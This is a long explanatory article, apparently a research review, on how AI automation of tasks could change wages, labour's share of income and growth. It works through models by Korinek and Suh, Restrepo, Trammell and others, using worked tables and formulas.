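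Very little of this would be visible soon in the private-business version. Annual growth in income per person rises from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with steady growth. The three paths are almost identical for about 75 years, so a stable labour share in 2050 would not show whether people were going to keep any tasks. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, summarises an article in which Charles Jones makes a similar case.

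In the computer version, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Updated figures that Charles Jones presented in May 2026 put growth in 2040 at 13%. But this version starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, and American output per hour rose only 2.4% over the latest year. If the whole economy does start to behave like the computer industry, it will do so later than these dates suggest. The private-business version has the opposite weakness. Its data end in 2023, before AI could do much work on its own, so they are little help in judging how fast AI is taking over tasks now.

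### From remaining tasks to remaining jobs

If machines do 95% of tasks, many more than 5% of jobs may still involve a person. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, treat a job as a bundle of core tasks and assume that it keeps a person until machines can do all of them. If machines can do a share b of all tasks, and each job is a random sample of t tasks, machines can do every task in a job with probability b^t, so the share of jobs that keep a person is 1 − b^t.

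With ten core tasks and b = 0.95, b^t is 0.60, so 40% of jobs keep a person.

| Share of tasks machines do | Jobs with 1 core task | 5 core tasks | 10 core tasks | 20 core tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 95% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |

Charles Jones contrasts radiologists with Uber drivers. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans. There are more radiologists now than there were then, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job. An Uber driver does little besides drive, so a self-driving car can replace the driver completely.

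The 40% is probably too high, because the tasks in a job are usually similar. A call-centre worker's ten tasks all involve talking and looking things up, so a machine that can do nine of them can probably do the tenth. If machines could do either all or none of the tasks in each job, only 5% of jobs would keep a person. Demirer and colleagues find that AI tends to take over neighbouring steps together, which also suggests that fewer jobs would mix automated and human tasks.

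A job that still needs a person may contain little human work. If each job has ten core tasks and 95% of tasks are automated, the jobs that still need a person have on average only 1.25 tasks for that person to do. If every task takes equal time, that is about an eighth of a working week, and a firm could merge eight such jobs into one. Whether it would depends on how much more it wants to produce, and on whether people use the saved time to do their remaining tasks better.

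Edhan and Hellman find that total labour income can shrink towards zero while income per surviving job holds steady or rises. Going from 98% to 99% of tasks automated halves the work left to people and nearly halves the share of ten-task jobs that still need a person, from 18% to 10%. Total labour income and the number of jobs fall together, so income per job hardly changes. Better tools or more capital for the remaining workers can then raise income per job.

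This result applies to jobs rather than to everyone who wants one. If the number of people who want work stays the same, each remaining job has to absorb more of them, and when total labour income goes to zero, so does pay per worker. In Edhan and Hellman's model, human and artificial labour are also substitutes, unlike the tasks in the example economy. Adding artificial labour raises total labour income only if the elasticity of substitution between the two is below 1/α, where α is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital. If α is 0.4, the threshold is 2.5.

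### People may train their replacements

Economists call the rising price of scarce human work the Baumol effect. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) show how the same scarcity could speed up the automation of the tasks people still do.

In Farboodi and colleagues' model, machines learn a task from data, and anyone who performs the task adds to that data. If nurses are in short supply, more labour goes into nursing, and that work generates the records and recordings from which machines learn to nurse. Farboodi and colleagues describe this as labour training its own replacement, and they note that firms are already trying to collect such data at work.

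When tasks are complements, machines in this model end up doing practically everything, and capital's share of income rises towards 100% because automation advances faster than the price of human work rises. Wages rise at first and then level off, because the gains from better machines and the losses from displacement exactly cancel. Adding investment in new machines makes output explode, but wages still stagnate. If tasks substitute for each other very easily, wages keep growing instead, because firms concentrate on the tasks that machines already do well and never automate the others.

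Jones and Tonetti's middle case, in which the human share shrinks forever and pay keeps rising, also has complementary tasks. The two models differ in how badly machines do the hardest tasks. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, data helps less on the hardest task than on the easiest, but only by a limited factor, so enough data makes machines good at everything. In Jones and Tonetti's middle case, machines get worse without limit as tasks get harder. Whether workers share in the growth depends on which assumption is right, and no data on past automation can settle that.

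Full automation can still take a very long time. Farboodi and colleagues find that, without new investment in machines, the share of tasks left to people eventually shrinks as a power of time. The power depends on η, which here measures how much more productive data makes machines. In their illustration η is 0.2, so ten times as much data makes a machine about 1.6 times as productive, and the human share falls in proportion to 1/t^0.25. Halving that share then takes 15 times as long as the process has already taken. With η at 0.5, it takes only as long as the process has already taken. The 0.2 is not an estimate, so these numbers show only how much the speed could vary. Machines could do the last tasks in this model, but people keep them because human labor costs less.

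### Will the last bottlenecks be human?

The Bayesian Investor blogger accepts Jones and Tonetti's model but expects the human bottlenecks to disappear much sooner. The post predicts that robots able to do general manual work as well as a typical person should arrive around 2030, and that by then machines should be more productive than people at whichever tasks growth requires. Some work, such as caring for dementia patients or playing sport, might stay human, but the economy could grow without more of it. The post predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest version.

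The argument is that AI has become general. Each older machine did one job, so automation had to proceed task by task, and the long tail of difficult tasks in past data comes from that process. A system that learns many tasks can apply what it learns from one to others. This argument has some theoretical support. In one version of Farboodi and colleagues' model, data from each task helps with every other task, directly or through a chain of tasks, so machines eventually do everything, however easily tasks substitute for each other.

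Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, adds that Jones and Tonetti's model assumes that research improves machines at every task by the same rule. In reality, inventors would aim at the bottlenecks, because automating them would be more profitable. If specialists earned 286 times what workers earned before automation, a firm that could build a machine to replace them would make a fortune. Coey also suggests that AI systems could act as digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment, which would directly ease the shortage of human labour.

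Charles Jones agrees that growth could explode but expects it to take decades. His main example is the self-driving car. In 2005, driverless vehicles completed a desert race run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, but more than 20 years later most cars still have a driver. Jones argues that growth cannot speed up much until machines have removed the vast majority of weak links, so automating many tasks does little for growth while others remain.

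The example supports a delay better than a permanent limit, since driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities. It also comes from the period when engineers built a separate system for each task. The opposing case, for robots by 2030, rests mostly on laboratory demonstrations of robots' dexterity and on rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, a trend seen largely in software. Even a capable robot has to be built in large numbers and cost less than a person. The disagreement is therefore mostly about when general-purpose robots will arrive and how quickly firms can make them. Once they are widely available, the value of σ matters much less.

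Bayesian Investor also expects that the weak links after 2030 will be things like energy. For wages, this could matter more than the date. Take the example economy with 99 machines per worker, and suppose that machines do 90% of tasks, people do 5%, and the last 5% depend on energy, which nobody can produce more of. Each energy task stays at its original amount of 1. Output is then

1/(0.0082 + 0.0025 + 0.05) = 16.5

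The energy term, 0.05, makes up 82% of the sum, so the owners of energy get 82% of all income. The wage is 0.68, less than people earned before automation, even though machines still cannot do their work. If the energy supply grew tenfold, the wage would be about 10.

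## Automation spreads faster than machines are built

With 99 machines per worker, the wage in the example economy keeps rising until machines do 90% of tasks. An economy is unlikely to have that many machines when it first becomes able to automate most of its work. A company can release a better AI model to millions of users in a day, but data centres, robots and power stations take years to build. If machines become able to do new tasks faster than firms can build more of them, wages can fall while there is still plenty of work that only people can do.

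### Three machines per worker

Suppose the example economy has only three machines per worker (X = 3).

| Share of tasks machines do | Output | Wage | Rent of one machine | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.7 | 1.65 | 0.02 | 96% |
| 50% | 3 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 60% | 3.6 | 2.04 | 0.51 | 57% |
| 75% | 4 | 1 | 1 | 25% |

Output rises all the way down the table, but the wage peaks at 50% automation. By 75% it is back where it was before any automation, although machines still cannot do a quarter of the tasks. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.57 to output, but the owners of the three machines receive 0.78 more than before, so the worker gets 0.21 less. As with 99 machines per worker, the wage falls because machines have become scarce and human work less so. At 75%, a machine rents for as much as a worker earns, so firms gain nothing by automating further.

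The position of the peak follows from the wage formula. The wage is the square of Y(1−b), so it is highest when the reciprocal of Y(1−b) is lowest. If h is the share of tasks left to people, 1−b, that reciprocal is

(1−h)²/(Xh) + h = 1/(Xh) + h(1 + 1/X) − 2/X

The product of 1/(Xh) and h(1 + 1/X) is the same for every h. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, which here means h² = 1/(1+X). Wages therefore peak when machines do a fraction 1 − 1/√(1+X) of tasks, or 50% with three machines per worker.

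The wage peaks when a machine rents for 0.25, a quarter of what a worker earned before automation, however many machines there are. More automation raises the wage as long as machines rent for less than that, and lowers it once they rent for more. Whether pay rises or falls therefore depends on the rental price of machines as well as the number of tasks left to people.

### How many machines would be enough

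Starting from three machines per worker and a wage of 2.25, we can ask how many machines the economy needs as automation spreads.

| Share of tasks machines do | Machines per worker that keep the wage at 2.25 | Machines per worker that put the wage at its peak | Peak wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 60% | 3.4 | 5.3 | 3.06 |
| 75% | 5.4 | 15 | 6.25 |
| 90% | 14 | 99 | 30 |
| 95% | 29 | 399 | 110 |

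Near the bottom of the table, each halving of the tasks left to people requires about twice as many machines to stop the wage from falling. Keeping it at its peak takes four times as many. If the machine stock grows more slowly than the human share of tasks shrinks, the wage falls back towards 1.

### Tasks ranked by difficulty

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model year by year whether investment keeps pace with automation. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task people can.

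They divide work into very small tasks. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides, reading students' faces and marking problem sets. They rank these tasks by complexity, preferably measured as the amount of computation a machine needs to do them, which differs from how hard the tasks feel to people. Arithmetic takes a machine almost no computation, while walking over uneven ground takes a great deal.

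Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and this limit rises exponentially, as the computing power used to train leading AI systems has done. Whether machines eventually do every task depends on how complex human work can get. The human brain has finite computing capacity, so there may be a hardest task, and once the limit passes it, machines can do everything. Alternatively, there may be a long tail of ever harder tasks, so that some always remain beyond machines. New occupations do not add new tasks. Prompt engineering, for example, recombines old ones such as stating a goal, reading a result and deciding whether to try again.

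The rest of the model is close to the example economy, with σ again at 0.5, but households now decide how much to invest in new machines. The economy starts with 4.6 machines per worker, which do 61% of tasks, and labour receives 66% of income. With that many machines, the wage is highest when machines do 58% of tasks, so the economy starts slightly past the peak. If nobody built another machine, any further automation would lower the wage from the first year.

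Korinek and Suh prove that the wage stays between two limits, however willing forward-looking households are to save. The wage would be at the lower limit if the machine stock never grew, and at the upper limit if the stock adjusted at once whenever automation advanced. With their numbers, when machines do 80% of tasks, the wage lies between 0.44 and 3 times its starting level, depending only on the speed of investment.

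### When capital keeps up

In the long run, the outcome depends on two growth rates. One is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The other is how fast the machine stock can grow once machines do nearly everything, which is 18% a year in Korinek and Suh's calibration. From their formulas we can work out what happens at different speeds of automation:

| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth per year | Long-run labour share |
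|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 57% |
| 5% | 10% | 29% |
| 9% | 18% | 0 |
| 12% | 12% | 0 |
| 17% | 2% | 0 |
| Over 18% | None, after a fall to the level of machine rents | 0 |

When human tasks disappear at a rate of up to 9%, machines are plentiful, and faster automation raises wages by putting more of them to use. Above 9%, a shortage of machines slows wage growth, and above 18%, automation outpaces the growth of the machine stock and wages fall. The first threshold is half the second because keeping the wage at its peak takes four times as many machines each time human tasks halve, so the machine stock has to grow twice as fast as those tasks disappear.

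For speeds between 9% and 18%, the paper's proposition gives a long-run labour share of one, but this looks like a mistake. Under the paper's own growth rates, wages rise more slowly than output in this range, which implies a labour share of zero. Pay can therefore grow quickly for ever while workers' share of income falls towards zero.

In one version of their abstract, Korinek and Suh say wages may rise forever if the tail of hard tasks is thick enough. In the National Bureau of Economic Research version, they say this may happen if automation proceeds slowly enough. These are the same condition, because the yearly loss of human tasks depends on the thinness of the tail multiplied by the speed of technical progress.

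The 18% figure is optimistic because it requires households to invest 56% of output. They do so in the model because machines return 40% a year after wear and tear. Jones and Tonetti put American investment at 20% of output. At that rate, with Korinek and Suh's other numbers, investment would only replace the machines that wear out, so the stock could not keep growing exponentially and even slow automation would eventually outpace it.

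### Four scenarios

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. For the two AGI scenarios, they use computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's May 2023 estimate that AGI could arrive in 5 to 20 years.

| Scenario | Speed of automation | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, never all of them | Grows about 2% a year | Grow almost as fast |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Growth settles at 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
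| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Growth takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A large share of tasks quickly, then a long tail | Rises as machines accumulate | Collapse early, then recover from about year 9 |

A collapse here means that the wage falls to the rent of a machine. With the paper's starting values, it drops 64%, from 1.40 to 0.50. Output meanwhile grows more than tenfold over 20 years (Korinek 2024, *The Economics of Transformative AI*). In both AGI scenarios the wage collapses before machines can do everything, because for some time too few tasks are left for humans to keep workers scarce, and there are too few machines to make up for it.

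The bout-of-automation scenario is the closest to what would happen if AI took over most office work and then stalled. Workers crowd into the remaining tasks, and pay falls as it does in the aggressive scenario. As investment catches up, labour becomes scarce again and pay grows with output. Nine years is a long wait, though, and the real one would probably be worse because the model leaves out unemployment and retraining.

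If the aggressive scenario is dated from Hinton's estimate, wages would have collapsed around the middle of 2026. American real hourly pay was still rising slowly in the third quarter of that year, so the scenario has not happened on that schedule. This is little evidence for or against the other three scenarios, which look much alike or could start later.

Korinek's university page, *Anton Korinek* (Darden School of Business), still lists the March 2024 draft of the paper, so its model and numbers stand as first published. Korinek's emphasis has since shifted. The scenarios for 2030, which Korinek helped write, add the unemployment and slow job changes that the 2024 model lacks. *Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2026), a keynote at the Bank of England, describes a fast-growing machine economy alongside a human economy whose bottleneck is human inputs such as personal contact.

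### Chips that cannot do anything else

All four scenarios let existing machines move freely to newly automated tasks. A harvester cannot review contracts, so Korinek and Suh also consider machines that can do only the task they were built for. Suppose a new model can do a large batch of office tasks, but firms have not yet bought the chips to run it, so people keep doing the work. As firms add chips, each one replaces some workers and wages fall. During this period, chips earn as much as the workers they replace. Once firms have enough chips to do the whole batch, adding more lowers the return on chips and raises wages.

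Pay therefore falls at first and then rises as investment continues, even if AI never improves again. Very high profits on chips would be a sign that the economy is still early in this adjustment, but they might not last, since firms can build more chips.

### Slowing automation down

Korinek and Suh also ask what a government would do if it cared only about wage growth. In the baseline AGI scenario, the government leaves automation unrestricted until year 14. After that, it slows automation so that machines take over only 9% of the remaining tasks each year, the rate at which wages grow fastest. Wages then keep growing exponentially instead of collapsing.

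Delaying automation reduces output only slightly at first, but the economy eventually gives up almost all of its potential output. Paying displaced workers out of the extra output from automation could leave everyone better off, if governments managed to organise it. A delay of a few years to let investment catch up is easier to defend than a permanent one.

### Why a fixed return protects the average wage

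Falls in pay like these seem impossible if firms can get as much capital as they want at a constant cost, since Acemoglu and colleagues found that automation then always raises the average wage. In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2017) use the same assumptions to prove, more broadly, that no new technology can lower the wage if there is one kind of worker and one kind of good.

Suppose firms produce output worth 100, paying 40 for machines and 60 to workers. A new technology lets the same people and machines produce 110. The machines still cost 40, because their owners get the same return as before. Competition leaves no extra profit, so the workers get 70. If firms then install more machines, the owner of each new one earns only what it adds to output, and workers lose nothing.

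The same thing happens in the example economy if investors supply any number of machines at a rent of 0.25. When automation goes from 50% to 60% of tasks, the machine stock rises from 3 to 5.3 per worker and the wage rises from 2.25 to 3.06. If the stock stays at 3, the wage falls to 2.04.

With many goods and several kinds of worker, the average wage still rises as long as machines and buildings do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. In most data, they have become cheaper. Some groups can lose, and together they can make up a majority of workers, but at least one group must gain. If workers can move freely between occupations, so that the pay gaps between jobs stay constant, all of them gain.

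Digitopoly's *an old result on automation and wages* (2019) points out that the economist Herbert Simon had already made the central argument. Simon also identified the exception, a technology that needs so much capital that interest rates jump. In a reply there, the economist Benjamin Moll writes that the result fails in his project with Łukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo, which assumes that the supply of capital at a constant return is limited.

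### When the return rises

The assumption of a fixed return fails in the first years after a burst of automation, because firms want more machines than exist and rents rise. In the example with 40 of machine costs, a 25% rise in rents would use up all 10 of the extra output, and a larger rise would cut wages. How quickly capital responds also determines whether the average wage rises or falls in the scenarios for 2030.

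People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so fast growth raises the return that investors demand. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, the return is 8% when growth is 2% a year and 40% when growth is 18%. Caselli and Manning say it is not clear to them why new technology would raise interest rates, but they compare economies that have finished adjusting and are not growing. In standard models, interest rates in such economies depend only on how impatient people are. Their theorem is therefore less reliable for the rapid growth that many people expect from AI than for ordinary technical change.

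The other assumptions can fail too. If AI reduces competition and lets firms charge higher markups, the gains may go to profits instead of wages. Average wages can also fall if technology makes machines more productive in consumer industries without making them cheaper to build, which raises the price of machines relative to consumer goods.

### Land, energy and minerals

Capital can also be permanently scarce. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, distinguishes inputs that firms can make more of from those they cannot. An advanced AI chip cost about $60,000 in 2024, but factories can make more, so the same computing power should soon cost much less. Land and minerals, by contrast, are limited, and so is energy, at least until new sources such as nuclear fusion become available.

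If an economy depends on a mineral in fixed supply, doubling people and machines no longer doubles output, and the mineral's owners can take the gains, as the owners of energy did in the example economy. Caselli and Manning acknowledge this exception, citing the case of robots that need a rare earth.

Korinek and Suh add a factor in fixed supply that receives 10% of income to their business-as-usual scenario. Wages would otherwise rise forever, but with this factor they peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years a worker earns no more than a machine. Each additional machine adds less to output than the one before, so investors eventually stop expanding the stock of machines. Automation continues, however, so wages fall even though some tasks always need people.

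The 10% is an illustration, and the model gives producers no way to economise on minerals. In practice, high prices encourage substitutes, as expensive land encouraged skyscrapers. Research could also offset scarcity. In another version of the model, machines automate research as well as production, and technology improves so quickly that wages rise without limit even after labour is no longer scarce. But the formal proof sets σ at one, which removes the bottlenecks between tasks. Korinek and Suh expect both faster research and scarce resources to matter, but have no model that combines them.

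### The labour share that maximises wages

In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik start from the wage identity and ask how far labour's share of income can fall before wages fall too. They prove that in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per worker.

Output per worker depends on capital per worker and on the technology in use, which Autor and Kausik describe by the labour share it produces. The wage is the labour share multiplied by output per worker. With capital per worker fixed, the wage varies only with the labour share, so the highest possible wage and the labour share that produces it depend only on capital per worker.

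In the example economy, the wage-maximising labour share is (1 + 1/√(1+X))/2, where X is the number of machines per worker. It is 75% when X is 3 and falls towards 50% as X grows. Automation reduces labour's share, and it raises wages if the share is above the wage-maximising level but lowers them if it is below.

Autor and Kausik fit a production function to data from the United States for 1954 to 2019 and from eleven other rich countries for shorter periods. They estimate that in all twelve, the labour share was high enough that lowering it would raise wages. In the United States, a 1% fall in the labour share would raise wages by 2.4%. The share fell by about 0.1% a year, which would have added about 0.24% a year to wages, or 16% of American wage growth. In the other countries the labour share rose slightly, and they estimate that this held back wage growth by about 6%.

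*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* also finds that wages can rise while labour's share of income falls, but derives this from the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour. It happens when the elasticity is between 1 and 1/α, where α is ordinary capital's share of income. The upper threshold is the same as in Edhan and Hellman's model. If α is a third, the range is from 1 to 3. AI raises both wages and labour's share when the elasticity is below this range, and lowers wages when it is above.

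### Testing the American estimate

The theorem is sound, but a change in the unit of capital can reverse the sign of the American estimate. When σ is close to one, as it is in Autor and Kausik's estimate of 0.92, the percentage rise in wages from a 1% fall in the labour share is roughly

labour share × ln(capital per hour of work) − 1

With a labour share of 60% and about $200 of capital per hour, roughly what their result implies, the formula gives 2.2, close to their 2.4. If we measure the same capital in thousands of dollars, capital per hour is 0.2 and the formula gives −2. A falling labour share would then reduce wages by about as much as it raised them in the first calculation, even though only the units have changed.

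The unit of capital matters because the formula assumes that one unit can do the work of one hour of labour. With these figures, an hour of labour costs about 300 times as much as renting a dollar's worth of capital for a year, so automation would be extremely cheap if a dollar's worth of equipment could really replace an hour's work. The example economy avoids this problem by counting capital in machines that each do as much as one worker, but nobody has measured the American capital stock that way.

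The effect on wages also depends on σ. Korinek and Suh's economy starts with a labour share of 66%, below its wage-maximising share of 71%, so automation without new machines lowers wages. Autor and Kausik's fitted curve implies that American wages would keep rising until the labour share had fallen to roughly a fifth. Both economies satisfy the theorem, but their predictions differ because σ is 0.5 in Korinek and Suh's and 0.92 in Autor and Kausik's, and because they count capital differently. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues' corrected average for the elasticity between capital and labour is 0.3, which would put the wage peak at a much higher labour share.

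The separate contributions of productivity, capital and the labour share add up to within about 1% of actual American wage growth. That match was likely because statisticians calculate productivity from whatever other inputs do not explain, so it does not settle how rapid automation would affect wages. The estimate is also an average over 65 years in which capital per worker rose steadily alongside automation. If AI automated a large share of tasks within a few years, before firms could build the machines, that average would be a poor guide to what happened to pay.

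## Machines can do every task

In all the cases so far, some tasks still needed people, and the scarcity of human labor could hold up pay. When machines can do every task, a worker earns what it costs to rent machines that do the same work. If a robot that sorts parcels as fast as a person rents for $20 an hour, no depot will pay a person $25 for the same work. If people accept $15, depots will hire them instead of robots, and competition between depots will push their pay up towards $20.

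### From 30 to 1

In the example economy with 99 machines per worker (X = 99), full automation has the same result as automating 99% of tasks. Output is 100, and each worker and each machine adds 1 to output and earns 1.

| | 10% of tasks need people, X = 99 | No task needs people, X = 99 | No task needs people, X = 999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 55 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wage | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| Rent of one machine | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
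| Labour share | 55% | 1% | 0.1% |

When machines can also do the last 10% of tasks, output rises by 45 and the wage falls by 29, so the machines' owners gain 74. A tax of about 30% on their income would be enough to repay workers what they lost.

With ten times as many machines, output is ten times as large, but the wage stays at 1. Adding machines no longer makes human work scarcer, because machines can do the workers' tasks too. This is Growiec's switch from partial to full automation, applied to the whole economy instead of one job.

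Wages fall further in a richer economy. With 9,999 machines per worker, people who do the 1% of tasks that machines can't do earn about 2,550. If machines can do those tasks too, the wage drops to 1, although output doubles.

### When people and compute add up

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar result for many ways of combining tasks. Restrepo assumes that a finite amount of computing power, or compute, can do any kind of work, which is his definition of AGI, and that compute keeps growing without limit. Compute here includes energy and the machines that do physical work. Restrepo also assumes that enough compute can make up for a missing human quality such as a therapist's empathy, for example with a system that knows the patient perfectly and never tires.

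Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Bottleneck work is essential to growth. If its amount stays fixed while output grows without limit, the value of an extra hour also grows without limit. Producing energy, growing food and keeping order are likely examples. The economy can grow while the amount of supplementary work stays fixed, and the price of that work won't rise very far. Restrepo suggests crafts, literature, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

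In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast on the chapter, Benzell and Fradkin classify work as a bottleneck if its elasticity of substitution, σ, is one or less, and as supplementary if σ is higher. Restrepo's definition of a bottleneck is wider. It includes work with any finite constant σ, because an hour of such work, in fixed supply, becomes ever more valuable as everything else expands. Work is supplementary only if there is a limit on how much anyone would pay for more of it.

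Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose that only people repair power lines, while compute does everything else and keeps growing. An hour of repairs becomes more and more valuable, but the compute needed to do the same repairs stays fixed. Eventually, repairing lines becomes the best use of that compute.

If all work is bottleneck work, output per worker settles at

output = A × (Q + E)

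where Q is the amount of compute per worker, E is the compute needed to do one worker's work, and A is what one unit of compute produces. Before AGI, more compute made people's work more valuable. Now the two simply add up, and a worker is worth E units of compute:

wage = A × E

labour share = E / (Q + E)

In the example economy, A and E are both 1 and Q is 99. As Q grows, output grows, the wage stays constant and the labour share tends to zero.

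E depends on what people choose to do. Suppose a technician can answer emails, which would take 1 unit of compute an hour, or fit boilers, which would take 20. The technician fits boilers and earns the cost of 20 units of compute an hour. People in supplementary work that is not automated earn less than the compute to replace them would cost, because otherwise firms would automate the work. Such work can provide steady jobs, but its pay cannot rise above the cost of that compute.

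### How much compute equals a worker

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^15 and 10^18 operations a second but does not put a price on them. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 10^15. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, a data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, cost $35 billion and draws 1.1 gigawatts. That works out to $50,000 and 1.6 kilowatts per chip. If the equipment runs constantly for four years and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, each chip costs about $1.60 an hour.

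| Operations per second that match a worker | H100 chips | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 1 | $1.60 |
| 10^16 | 10 | $16 |
| 10^17 | 100 | $160 |
| 10^18 | 1,000 | $1,600 |

The average American job pays about $34 an hour, enough to rent 21 chips for an hour. We therefore cannot tell from the estimates of the brain's computing power whether a machine worker would be far cheaper or far more expensive than a person. The blog Strange Loop Canon assumes that an AGI could run on a single H100 and arrives at a similar hourly cost, $1.50 to $2.

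Software could need much more compute than a brain for the same work, or much less. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Even if a worker's job needs 1,000 chips today, three more years at that pace would cut the cost of doing it to under $1 an hour. Physical work would also need a robot body, which the table leaves out.

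The table shows what chips cost to supply, but the wage depends on the rent they can earn. If one chip could do an average American's job, firms would bid up its rent from $1.60 towards $34. Its owner would make a large profit, so investors would order more chips. Some of this may already be happening. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted in June 2026 that, even though better chips had come out, an H100 cost more to rent than it had three years earlier because better AI models had made its time more valuable.

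Computing capacity is still small relative to the human population. Restrepo puts the world's capacity at 10^21 operations a second, based on a 2023 estimate. That is now too low, since the New Carlisle data centre alone has about 70% as much. Even using the lowest estimate of the brain's computing capacity, 10^21 would have to double 13 times to match eight billion people. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million copies of a leading model at once, or billions of copies of more efficient ones. Giving each of the world's more than three billion workers 99 machines would take hundreds of billions of machines.

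### A zone without machines

Restrepo proves that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as they did before there was any compute. Suppose 1% of workers left the automated economy and produced everything the old way, without machines. They would produce as much per person as people did before automation. If they had been adding less than that to the automated economy, their leaving would raise total output. But competition already arranges production so that no such move can raise output, which means workers must be adding, and earning, at least that much there.

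This result offers limited reassurance because it compares wages with those in an economy that has no compute, whereas today's workers already benefit from machines that do part of the work. In the example economy, the wage can fall from 30 to 1 without breaking the rule. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published response to the chapter, also doubt that workers would gain if the starting point were today's partial automation. The result covers the sum of all wages, so some people could still lose a great deal. It also assumes that people in the valley need nothing that machines outside are using.

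How wages reach their final level depends on whether compute or software arrives first. If the software exists but compute is scarce, firms automate gradually, and total wages rise throughout, though pay for particular skills falls for a time. If compute is plentiful but software is the limit, machines take over each task as soon as the software can do it. Pay for a skill then drops suddenly when machines become able to do the last task that needed it.

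Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute will grow as smoothly as Restrepo assumes, because chips have become harder to improve. They cite a study of computer vision which found that, even if costs halved every year, people would remain cheaper than machines for decades in many tasks that machines could already do. AI costs have recently fallen much faster than that.

In a second version of the model, machines also do all scientific research, and new ideas make both people and compute more productive. Restrepo finds that technology then grows at the growth rate of compute divided by β, which measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If compute grows 20% a year and β is 4, technology grows 5% a year and output 25%. Restrepo's formulas imply that wages would also grow 5% a year, so pay could rise indefinitely even as workers' share of income shrank towards zero.

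### Higher output, smaller share

The wage is output per worker multiplied by the labour share. Philip Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, points out that in almost any economic model of full automation, output rises a great deal and the labour share falls a great deal, but theory alone does not settle which change is bigger. That depends on how closely machines can replace people, and on whether doubling all the people and machines doubles output.

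| Doubling people and machines makes output | Machines replace people imperfectly | Machines replace people perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Less than double | Wage can rise or fall | Wage falls |
| Double | Wage rises | Wage can rise or fall, then stays flat |
| More than double | Wage rises | Wage rises |

In Trammell's example of imperfect replacement, σ between people and machines is 2, so machines could produce everything alone, but people still add something slightly different. The wage rises from 1 to 11 with 99 machines per worker and to 101 with 9,999, while the labour share falls to 9% and then 1%. If σ stays constant, long-run wage growth equals output growth divided by σ. With output growing 20% a year, wages would grow 2% a year even if σ were 10.

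In Restrepo's model, wages stop growing because some finite amount of compute can match a person exactly, so firms buy that compute once human work becomes expensive enough. If people always contribute something that no amount of compute can fully replace, wages can keep rising. This difference could be too small to notice in any single job and still determine long-run wages.

When machines can perfectly replace workers and doubling all inputs doubles output, the wage settles at a level that depends on the price of a robot. Suppose workers receive two-thirds of income and capital one-third, and each worker uses equipment worth $200,000. A robot that does a worker's job earns a worker's wage, and the equipment that each worker or robot uses earns half as much. Investors buy robots and equipment until a dollar spent on either earns the same return. This happens when each worker or robot has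 equipment worth half the price of a robot.

| Price of a robot | Equipment per worker or robot | Wage compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $25,000 | 0.5 times |
| $400,000 | $200,000 | the same |
| $500,000 | $250,000 | 1.08 times |
| $50 million | $25 million | 5 times |

Cheap robots lower pay, as a sudden wave of immigration would, because people have to share equipment with so many of them. If robots are expensive, investors build up much more equipment before buying any, and the extra equipment raises people's pay. At $50,000 of data centre per H100, pay would halve if one chip could do a worker's job, and rise fivefold if it took 1,000 chips. But chips can run day and night, about four times as long as a full-time employee works, and accounting for this would lower both wage estimates by more than a third.

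This calculation also shows why predictions of wages after full automation are fragile. Trammell criticises Korinek and Suh's estimate, in which wages collapse to a low level, because it depends on which parameter they held fixed as machines became perfect substitutes for workers. Holding a different parameter fixed could give almost any wage.

Wages can also fall when doubling all inputs doubles output and machines are imperfect substitutes for people, if machines can do more than one job. Suppose some machines help people, as a lorry helps a driver, and others work alone in automated factories. In a simple version of Trammell's example, a worker with four machines earns 1, and each machine earns 0.25. If machines in the automated factories become ten times as productive, investors move machines there until each worker has only 0.04 of a machine to work with, and the wage falls to 0.1. Caselli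 and Manning's guarantee for the average wage fails here because the return on capital rises. If the tools that people use improve as quickly as the automated factories do, wages rise.

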